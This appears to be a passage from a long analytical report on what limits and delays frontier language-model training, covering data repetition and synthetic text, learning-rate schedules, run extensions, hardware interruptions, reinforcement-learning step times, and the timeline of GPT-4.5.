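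There is also evidence that developers could gain far more from repeating text if they changed their training methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested training on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, models of up to 1.4 billion parameters soon began to memorise the text, and their predictions on new text got worse. Raising weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation, to about 30 times its usual value fixed this. The best single model then did as well as the standard method would with 2.1 times the data.

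Kim and colleagues did better still by training five models separately and averaging their predictions, which helped as much as having 3.75 times the data. Their headline figure of 5.17 is the estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models. Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but they also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the improvement.

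This saves text but uses far more compute. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the five-model group took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what an efficiently sized model would use on one pass over 200 million tokens. No frontier developer has enough compute to train at that ratio. A milder version may be worthwhile when the text is scarce and valuable. In a test on mathematical data, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

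Kim and colleagues found similar savings with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the savings to persist with more tokens. Qin and colleagues expect repetition to lose value as models grow. The two groups varied different things, and nobody has published a test large enough to settle the matter.

Another way to reuse text is to change the kind of model. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a passage, and different words are masked on each pass over the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models need two to five times as much data as ordinary ones when trained on it only once. But they estimate that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could be trained on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its performance got worse. Training this model, which is small enough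 to run on one chip, would take 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

A developer can have another model rewrite a page as questions and answers, a table or an encyclopedia entry, instead of repeating the same page in training. Qin and colleagues cite two early studies of this method. In a 2024 study by Maini and colleagues, rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster. A 2025 study by Kang and colleagues found speed-ups of five to ten times when about 30 percent of the text was rephrased.

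Qin and colleagues' own results are much less favourable to rewriting. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write up to 16 versions of each document. Rewriting beat repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, but repetition was better above about 190 million. Their formula implies that unlimited rewriting adds at most 0.7 times the original text for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and almost nothing for a 7-billion-parameter model.

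The choice of rewriter probably explains some of this. A small model can rearrange a page's content but can add little to it, and a larger model trained on its output may learn its mistakes. Frontier developers can use far stronger models. The formula therefore describes paraphrasing by small models better than it describes projects like the K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

However, the model that generates the text doesn't always need to be stronger than the one trained on it. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model clearly outperformed the first. Training only on a model's output can make the next model worse, a failure known as model collapse, which they avoided by keeping the real text in the mixture.

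Writing good synthetic text could take substantial compute. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one. The forecast assumed that letting the older model reason step by step improves its writing about as much as ten times more training would, but takes ten times the compute to run. Generating the dataset would then take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of about five months. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, since no developer had shown that the technique works for frontier pretraining. The K2 Team probably used far less compute on synthetic text, relative to its training run, because it was not trying to exceed the abilities of the model writing the text by as much.

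### Adding good data early or late

Developers used to save worked solutions to problems for post-training, but they now also mix them into pretraining, which affects scheduling. If this data helps most at the beginning of pretraining, a developer whose best data isn't ready has a reason to postpone the run. But if it helps nearly as much later, the developer can start the run and add the data when it is ready.

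Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (*Front-Loading Reasoning*, 2025) made the strongest case for training on reasoning data early. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. They trained one only on general text. For the others, a fifth of the text was reasoning data from a small, carefully chosen set, a large and varied one, or both. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way on the small set, and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning.

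| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 | |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 | |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The numbers are average scores in percent. Each stage used a different set of tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The model without early reasoning data never caught up. Doubling its fine-tuning data raised its score to only 34.0.

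But this doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The models that saw 200 billion tokens of reasoning data early also got the later fine-tuning, so they saw much more reasoning data overall than the models they were compared with. Doubling the far smaller fine-tuning set doesn't make up the difference. The small set used early had only 1.2 million examples, so it must have been repeated many times to fill 200 billion tokens, which would also help explain why the varied set did better.

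Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps. They kept mathematical solutions at 20 percent of all the training text and varied when the solutions began to appear. The loss on a test of school mathematics was 1.744 when they appeared from the start, 1.754 when they began after 2,000 steps, 1.771 when they began after 4,000, and 2.411 when they were all in the last 2,000 steps. Delaying the solutions never lowered the loss, but a delay of up to 40 percent of the run raised it by only 1.5 percent.

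They also varied the proportion of solutions in the training data, using 10 billion tokens in total. The loss was lowest, at 1.608, with 20 percent solutions, compared with 1.785 with no solutions. At 50 percent the benefit had almost gone, and a model trained on solutions alone failed badly, with a loss of 7.5. Only 277 million tokens of solutions were available, so that model was trained on each solution about 36 times.

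*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise recommends adding specialised data as early as possible. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, following Akter and colleagues, was trained on reasoning examples in every phase of pretraining. The model's early pretraining used passages of about 4,000 tokens, but a strong model's worked solution often exceeds 10,000, so the team had to shorten solutions without losing the answers.

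A model may need only a little exposure to a kind of problem in pretraining for later training to build on it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems set in different situations. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve hard problems set in one kind of situation if that kind made up 1 percent of pretraining, but not if it made up 0.1 percent or less. For the same compute, training on more targeted text before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems.

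Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, questioned whether these stages need to be separate. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved puzzles, followed by reinforcement learning on new puzzles. In one version, each stage ended before the next began. In the other, they added the solved puzzles during the last part of pretraining and kept them in the mix throughout reinforcement learning. The overlapping version was more accurate for the same total compute.

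Together these results give a developer little reason to delay a run while waiting for more good data. Including a small sample of the data early and adding the bulk before the final stretch of training seems to capture most of the benefit, which fits with xAI's late addition of data from the coding tool Cursor to Grok 4.5. But the evidence that isolates timing comes from very small models, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the small loss from delay grows or disappears after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

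### How much text a frontier run needs

The need for text follows from two relations already given. If compute is 6 × parameters × tokens and there are 20 tokens per parameter, then

tokens = 20 × √(compute / 120)

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens. Fivefold annual growth in compute raises the number of tokens needed by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

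Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Going from 58 trillion to 300 trillion takes

ln(300 / 58) / ln 2.24 ≈ 2 years

If Anthropic's Mythos Preview really took 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2026, the largest runs would reach the limit in early 2028.

The supply of 300 trillion tokens almost certainly includes repetition already, so multiplying it by four passes to get 1,200 trillion would count repetition twice. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, and notes that the FineWeb team discarded about 85 percent of its raw text. Discarding the same share would leave 75 trillion tokens, and four passes over those would make 300 trillion. By this estimate, fresh text of good quality runs out only about four months of growth after a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The rest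 of the stock has to come from repetition, which is the least certain part given Qin and colleagues' results.

Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* points out that a developer also has to pay to run the model, which favours a smaller one trained on more text. Mixture-of-experts models favour even more text, because they use fewer parameters on each token and so can process many more tokens with the same compute. They may also need more text to learn well. In K2, about one sixteenth of the parameters are active at a time, so a typical expert learns from only a small part of the training text.

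DeepSeek's V4-Pro read 673 tokens for each active parameter. The table compares the need at that ratio with the standard one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at V4-Pro's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 335 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 750 trillion |
| 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 289 trillion | 1,700 trillion |

At V4-Pro's ratio, a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would already exceed the estimated stock. But developers can change the ratio. A developer that ran short of text could make each expert larger or use more of them at once, and accept a model that costs more to run. The first effect of scarce text on sparse models is therefore a higher cost per answer.

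### Whether text is the limit now

The case that data already limits training starts with estimates, cited by Kim and colleagues, that web text grows 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that developers would hit a "data wall" for text in about five years, after using the entire indexed web in a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Assuming instead that developers can train only on the usable stock of text, and that compute grows fivefold a year, brings the date forward by about a year. The best text should run short sooner, because books and reputable newspapers are a small part of the total and their publishers are the most likely to sue or demand payment. A GPT-4.5 researcher also said the team had become more limited by data than by compute.

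Yet known training runs have used only a small part of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, and V4-Pro used 33 trillion, about a ninth of the stock. Companies that keep their datasets secret may use more.

Images and video could add greatly to the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that comes to over 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the text. Allowing for growth, filtering and repetition, Epoch AI put the total supply by 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide because the size of the stock, its quality, the number of useful passes and the efficiency of encoding are all uncertain.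 More fundamentally, Epoch AI found too little research to tell whether training on video makes a model better at programming or mathematics.

So a shortage of text hasn't stopped anyone from training a larger model. But with each further increase in compute, developers must use worse pages, repeat more data or pay for synthetic text, so the model improves less than the Chinchilla law predicts for fresh data. This shortfall probably matters already for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. How fast it grows depends mostly on synthetic data, which the largest developers know much more about than they have published.

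### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers rather than text to imitate, and only some tasks are useful to a given model. Zhang and colleagues pretrained their models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made the models more consistent but didn't let them solve anything new, even with 128 tries. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, let them solve even harder ones.

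Tasks that are too hard teach nothing either. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and makes n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Song and colleagues' method learns only from successful attempts. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, 16 attempts produce at least one success 15 percent of the time, and 128 attempts do so 72 percent of the time. As the model improves, easy tasks lose their value and formerly impossible ones become useful, so a developer needs a new supply of tasks for each generation of models.

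Chip time for the attempts is affordable. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters writes 30,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred attempts. At two operations per parameter per token, one success takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is 50 minutes on one H100 at 10 percent utilization, or $1.25 to $2.50 at Denain and Wu's rental prices. These numbers are illustrative, and tasks that take an agent hours would cost far more.

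Writing the tasks can be the larger expense. Zhang et al. and Song et al. both generated theirs with software that can make puzzles of any difficulty and check the answers, so their supply was practically unlimited. Mathematics and programming partly share this advantage because proof checkers and software tests can grade answers. For legal, medical or business work, people have to design each task and a way to mark it. Developers publish little about what they pay for this, but if each task took an expert five hours at $100 an hour, 100,000 tasks would cost $50 million and occupy 250 people for a year. That is little compared with a frontier training run of a billion dollars or more, but hiring the people and checking their work takes months. A developer that starts too late can have the chips and a finished base model before the tasks are ready.

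### From small models to frontier models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those whose pace it is supposed to explain.

| Experiment | Largest run (FLOP) | A 10²⁷ FLOP run is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, filtering | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9,000× |
| Akter and colleagues, early reasoning data | 4.8 × 10²² | 21,000× |
| Kim and colleagues, repetition (five models) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 7 million× |
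| Song and colleagues, overlapping stages | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 70 million× |
| Huang and colleagues, timing | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 110 million× |

These totals come from multiplying six by parameters and tokens, and the figure for Song and colleagues covers pretraining only.

Rankings of datasets carry over fairly well from small models to large ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. Scores for 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for 7-billion-parameter models, which took almost 300 times as much compute to train. For 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.98. A developer can therefore use small runs to rule out most bad ways of preparing data.

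The best settings, however, change with scale. In the study of 500 models, the share of text worth keeping rose tenfold between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP. If the trend continued, this kind of filtering would stop helping at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. Mohri and colleagues' much higher estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP is compatible with this because it concerns raw Common Crawl, while the study of 500 models started with text that had already been through a first cleaning. The point at which filtering stops helping therefore depends heavily on the starting pool. The value of repeating text also changed with model size, as did whether repeating or rewriting it worked better.

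A multiplier measured at 10²² FLOP is therefore weak evidence about the multiplier at 10²⁷. To find out how strictly to filter data or how often to repeat it, a developer has to run tests close to the size of the model it plans to train, using chips that could otherwise train that model.

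## Experiments and logs on stopping, restarting and extending a run

A developer can't simply end a training run on the day the model seems good enough, because the adjustments to the parameters have to shrink before the end. The traditional way of shrinking them requires the developer to choose the end date before the run starts. Newer schedules leave the end date open, so the developer has to decide during the run whether more training is worth the chip time.

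### Why a run needs a planned ending

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. At a high rate, the model improves fast, but the parameters keep overshooting and never settle. Lowering the rate then reduces the error quickly. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is therefore worse than a model trained on the same amount of text with a schedule planned to end there.

For years, most developers of language models lowered the rate along half a cosine wave:

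rate = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × [1 + cos(πt / T)]

Here t is the time since the start and T is the planned length of the run. The minimum learning rate is usually a tenth of the peak. T affects the learning rate at every step, so if the end date changes halfway through, the earlier steps will have used the wrong rates for the new length.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues set learning rate schedules for up to five times as many steps as they then ran. The model was clearly worse when they planned for over 25 percent too many steps. Continuing past the planned end doesn't work well either. By then the learning rate is too low for much progress, and raising it again makes the error jump and recover slowly, as Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*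 (2024).

A misunderstanding of this effect once helped mislead developers about how large to make their models and how much text to train them on. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used schedules of the same length for all their models and treated intermediate checkpoints as the results of shorter runs. This underestimated how well shorter runs would do with schedules matched to their length. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the error contributed to the advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

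### Finishing from any checkpoint

The main alternative is warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only in the last 10 to 20 percent. The schedule before that drop doesn't depend on the end date, so the developer can save a checkpoint, lower the rate to get a finished model, and later return to the checkpoint and continue at the full rate.

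Hägele and colleagues compared the cosine and WSD schedules on a 210-million-parameter model and found almost no difference in final error when the WSD decay lasted a fifth of the run. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.26 on standard benchmarks with cosine and 46.20 to 46.23 with WSD. In a long run of the smaller model, a decay over only 5 percent of the run nearly matched cosine. They also tested an 8-billion-parameter model, but in a single run on only 12 billion tokens.

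Later results are mixed. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a training error of 3.125 with both cosine and a 20 percent decay, but 3.234 with a 10 percent decay. The 10 percent result is hard to interpret because training with no decay gave a lower error, 3.188. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports that WSD did worse than a well-tuned cosine schedule at both lengths tested. A deeper problem is that the best peak learning rate in the same paper was half as high for the longest runs as for the shorter ones. A developer that tunes the rate for a short run and then extends that run therefore ends up with a rate that is too high.

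In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single run could produce a good model at whatever length it was stopped. They trained models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, keeping the learning rate constant or lowering it slowly on a schedule that didn't depend on when the run would end. Instead of a final decay, they averaged the parameters over recent steps, which cancels much of the overshooting. They compared the results with separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own length, up to 32 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With settings chosen at 4 times the usual length, the smaller model's error stayed within about 0.005 of the best cosine run at every later length. The larger model beat cosine throughout, though they trained it only to 16 times the usual length.

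These experiments suggest that a developer loses little by leaving the end date open, although none of the long comparisons used a model with more than a billion parameters. But a developer that decides to extend a run after the decay has to repeat the decay period at the full learning rate. In a 90-day run with a 10 percent decay, that means returning to the checkpoint from day 81 and repeating nine days of training.

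Developers use both schedules. Meterez and colleagues list Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models trained with cosine, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, among those trained with WSD.

### What another month of training is worth

The Chinchilla law, which relates loss to the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D), gives a way to estimate the value of extending a run. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, it is

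loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Training the same model for twice as long on fresh text divides the last term by 2^0.28, or about 1.21, which cuts it by about 18 percent. The other terms, including the parameter term, stay the same however long the run lasts.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the errors worse. Their version is

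loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

With the revised constants, doubling the training tokens cuts the token term of the loss by 22 percent. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.081 and the token term is 0.075. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by 0.017, or 11 percent of the reducible loss (the sum of the two terms). The original constants also give 11 percent.

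A new, larger model can reduce both terms, but it has to relearn what the old one already learned. The table uses the refitted formula to compare the two options for the same additional compute. The comparison assumes that the extension keeps the old methods and that the new run divides its compute efficiently between parameters and text.

| Extra compute, relative to the original run | Removable loss cut by extending | Gain in efficiency a new run needs to match this | Time for methods to improve that much, at threefold a year |
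|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 7% | 2.9× | 12 months |
| 1× | 11% | 1.9× | 7 months |
| 2× | 16% | 1.3× | 3 months |
| 3× | 19% | 1.1× | 1 month |

If the extra compute is more than about 3.7 times the original, a new run wins even with the old methods.

At the end of a three-month run, the best methods are three months newer than those used in the run. The table implies that a developer with a fixed number of chips should then extend the run rather than start again, unless it has more than about six further months for training. The total of nine months is close to the limit that Epoch AI derived from economic arguments. This agreement is partly luck, because the two calculations share only the rate at which methods improve.

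Developers stop runs at three months partly because many models already have far more text than the efficient amount. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, for example, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 tokens per parameter. In the loss formula, its parameter term is 0.244 and its token term is 0.035. Training it on another 11 trillion tokens would cut its removable loss by 3 percent. With the same extra compute, Hugging Face could train a new model with 6 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, and its removable loss would be 15 percent lower than SmolLM3's. Each answer from the larger model would cost about twice as much to produce. These percentages are rough because the formula comes from models with far fewer tokens per parameter, but the gap between them is large.

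The formula also converts differences in error between schedules into amounts of text and training time. For Meterez and colleagues' smaller model at the end of its longest run, an error gap of 0.005 is equivalent to training on about 7 percent more text, or six days of a 90-day run. That is less than the nine days a developer loses by repeating a decay.

### Continuing an old model with new data

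The comparison so far assumes that the extension uses text similar to the original. Developers often want to update a finished model with newer text, but this can make the model forget some of what it knew.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared updating a model every month with retraining from scratch, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on each later month in turn, dividing the remaining tokens equally among those months. They also trained seven models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff.

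Training only on each new month's text made the model forget older pages, on which its average error was 0.082 higher than that of the newest model trained from scratch. Drawing half of each month's text from earlier months, a technique called replay, cut the gap to 0.007. Also lowering the peak learning rate from one month to the next closed it. With both changes, the updated model matched or beat the series of models trained from scratch on almost all the measurements of web text, using 440 billion tokens instead of 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times less compute.

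Updating a model saves more compute the more often the developer would otherwise retrain from scratch. The newest of the seven fresh models used about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model, and scored 50.6 percent on 22 general tests, against 50.1 percent for the best updated model. A developer that wanted only one model, in July 2024, would have done better to start from scratch.

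Whether replay helps also depends on the subject. It helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library from the 2000s whose documentation appears mostly in older pages. It hurt with PyTorch, a library first released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than PyTorch.

Other experiments had broadly similar results. In *EvoLM* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at general tasks as its training on specialised text increased to 50 billion tokens, though mixing in a little of the original text limited the decline. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that continuing to train an old model matched training from scratch with 2.7 times less computation, but this required changes to the starting parameters, the training objective, the choice of examples and the settings. Simply starting from the old model's parameters took about as long as starting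 from random ones.

None of these experiments tested a new network design or a much larger model, either of which usually requires a restart. Li, Armandpour and colleagues also kept the same tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, for all eleven years.

### What delays runs in practice

Sometimes a developer has to restart because the run was faulty from the beginning. Hugging Face documented such a case in *The Smol Training Playbook*. It had reserved 384 H100s for about a month to train SmolLM3, and it set the length of the run at 11 trillion tokens based on what those chips could process in that time, rather than on any measurement of the model.

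Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The shared storage system was full and kept removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset, which the software had to fetch again. The team copied the data to each server, but the slowdowns continued because the program that fed text to the chips built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. The program had worked in short tests because the index stayed small. Its replacement read long documents in order, so a single poor file could fill a batch. The team had to shuffle the text again before relaunching.

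The second launch ran smoothly for two days, and the training error looked normal. After about a trillion tokens, Hugging Face compared the model with checkpoints from its predecessor and found it was doing worse, although it had nearly twice the parameters and better data. The team traced the problem to the software that split the model between pairs of chips. It had used the same random numbers to set the starting parameters on both chips in a pair. Fixing this took a day. Hugging Face restarted the run because the flawed model would probably have ended up no better than its predecessor at almost twice the cost.

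The team lost about a trillion tokens of training to the restart, or 9 percent of the planned run. It would have lost much more if it had compared checkpoints only at the end. In a frontier run, which can last three months, finding a similar fault after 9 percent of the training would waste about eight days of the whole cluster's time.

Arcee's Trinity Large is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many small networks called experts. It has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them on each token. In the first few runs, the model gradually sent too much of the text to some experts until others stopped being useful, and progress stalled. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the team lowered the learning rate and changed two other settings. Each change helped for a while, but then the problem returned. The team also added a penalty to stabilise training,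 but a bug set its strength to zero.

*Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), a set of slides about the same project, adds that the cluster was new and unstable and that updating a software library had slowed training by 10 percent. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a month to process 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training required 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run should have taken only nine days at 40 percent utilization. Very sparse models usually run less efficiently than that, and the month may include failed attempts, so we can't calculate how much time the collapses added.

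Hardware failures are more frequent, but each usually takes away less training time. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Meta still kept the chips doing useful training more than 90 percent of the time. If each unexpected interruption had stopped training for 15 minutes, together they would have taken up about 8 percent of the 54 days.

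If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day. If each stop lasted 15 minutes, the cluster would lose about half its time. A developer at that scale has to recover much faster, keep spare servers ready or let the rest of the cluster continue when a few chips fail.

*HLAT* (2024), which covers models trained on Amazon's Trainium chips, reports that the system was working 78 percent of the time in a trial run without automatic recovery, and 99 percent of the time with software that replaced faulty servers and restarted training by itself. Hugging Face found that a replacement server needed an hour and a half to copy the training data from another machine, so it kept one spare server with the data already loaded.

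*Compass* (2024), on a language model for South-east Asia, reports at least 20 restarts and a longest uninterrupted stretch of about 12 days. Olmo 3 lost roughly a fifth of its pretraining chip time to crashes, restarts and slow running. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes the frequency of interruptions more to the cluster than to the training software, and its team worked mainly on making restarts faster.

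Hardware faults took up between 1 and about 20 percent of training time in these logs. A developer can plan for that by reserving more chips or more days. Faults in the method are less predictable, because the developer may not notice them for days and may then have to discard all the training done so far. Teams that publish their logs may be more willing to describe such mistakes than frontier companies, which mostly keep their restarts secret.

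### Why reinforcement learning takes calendar time

A reinforcement learning step normally cannot finish until the slowest attempt in its batch does, however many chips the developer has. *DORA* (2026) reports that generating attempts takes 50 to 80 percent of the time in each step.

Slow attempts are common when the model works as an agent that runs commands and tests. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. *Pacemaker* (2026) describes a single step in which the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, and the software needed all eight results for a task to calculate which were better than average. For one task, seven attempts finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470. Three quarters of the tasks were complete after 314 seconds, but the last took 501.

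At 501 seconds per step, a developer can make at most 172 updates a day, even if adjusting the parameters takes no time. The table extends this calculation to longer tasks, using a thousand updates as a round number for illustration.

| Slowest attempt in the batch | Updates per day | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 501 seconds | 172 | 6 days |
| 1 hour | 24 | 42 days |
| 3 hours | 8 | 125 days |
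| 1 day | 1 | 2.7 years |

With three-hour tasks, this stage alone would take longer than the pretraining of GPT-4 or Grok 3.

*DARTS* (2026) reviews several ways developers have found to avoid waiting. A team can start more tasks than it needs and postpone the slow ones, or pause unfinished attempts and resume them after the next update. It can also have some chips generate attempts all the time while others update the model whenever enough results have arrived. The team behind Solar Open 2, a model released in July 2026, used this last method, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

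However, some results come from an outdated version of the model, and learning from them can make training unstable or the model worse. A developer who updates the model every 501 seconds will have made 21 updates by the time a three-hour attempt finishes, and 172 by the end of a day-long one. Short attempts also finish first, so the model could learn mostly from those at the start. To avoid this, the Solar team generated several batches in advance and chose attempts of different lengths for each update.

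Separating the jobs therefore removes the limit on the number of updates, but the developer still has to wait hours or days to see how a changed model handles a long task, which also slows research. In Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that as models think for longer, "you get bottlenecked by wall-clock time". Researchers can run some experiments side by side, but they need the results of one set to choose the next. Brown calls this perhaps the strongest argument for expecting slow progress.

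Long tasks also provide little information for the compute they use. An attempt graded only as pass or fail gives at most one bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a task at the edge of a model's ability can take more than a million tokens, so the model gains less than one bit per million tokens it writes. The article estimates that pretraining offers about a million times as much information per FLOP. But bits are a poor measure of value, because learning which of two long strategies succeeds may be worth far more than predicting the next word of an ordinary web page.

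### Why progress hasn't visibly slowed

Progress did not slow as models took on longer tasks, although it should have if longer tasks make training slower. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for the best explanation. The evidence that progress did not slow comes mostly from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, that length was growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026.

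Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers three explanations. First, companies may be getting far more out of their chips by fixing training software bugs, which can waste more compute than any clever method saves. Second, progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, because people find it hard to judge models about as capable as themselves. Third, a model can become more useful through traits such as persistence or familiarity with its tools, which may take much less training than a general gain in intelligence.

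Another explanation for the recent acceleration, given in a comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, is that companies quickly raised reinforcement learning's share of compute from a very small level to that of pretraining. They can do this only once, and the comment estimates that it moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizable part of compute spending. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* expects progress to continue at a fairly steady rate because past trends already include many advances of this kind.

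The step times are consistent with a one-off gain. When the slowest attempts take eight minutes, a thousand updates take less than a week, and a company can improve its model mainly by running more attempts on more chips. Time becomes a serious limit only when attempts take hours. We can't use METR's measure to tell when that happens, because a model may finish in minutes a task that takes a person all day. Faster chips or models that need fewer tokens would delay the limit. Goedecke's explanations could also all be true, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell them apart, since frontier companies don't publish how long their attempts take or how many updates they make.

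## Histories of particular models: what ended, delayed or redirected their training

Frontier companies don't publish training logs as the open projects do, so finding out why a leading model came late means combining announcements, interviews, news reports and outsiders' estimates, which often conflict. For each model, the useful facts are what chips and data the developer had, why a run ended or a plan changed, and when the result came out. None of OpenAI, xAI and Google has disclosed all of these for any recent model.

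### GPT-4.5 and the wait for a cluster

OpenAI released GPT‑4.5 in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". Members of the team discussed the work in a podcast that April, and Deciphr AI's machine-made notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quote much of what they said. The project began about two years before the podcast, when the team already knew a large new cluster was coming. Planning and trial runs took about a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, the main run then took 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024, and OpenAI released the model five months after it ended. The main run therefore took up an eighth to a quarter of the roughly 22 months from start to release.

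The availability of the cluster seems to have determined when GPT-4.5's training began. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's knowledge ends in October 2023. Training began about seven months later. OpenAI wasn't waiting for newer text, though it may have spent some of that time cleaning the text it had. It may also have needed those months for trial runs, so the cluster is only the most likely explanation.

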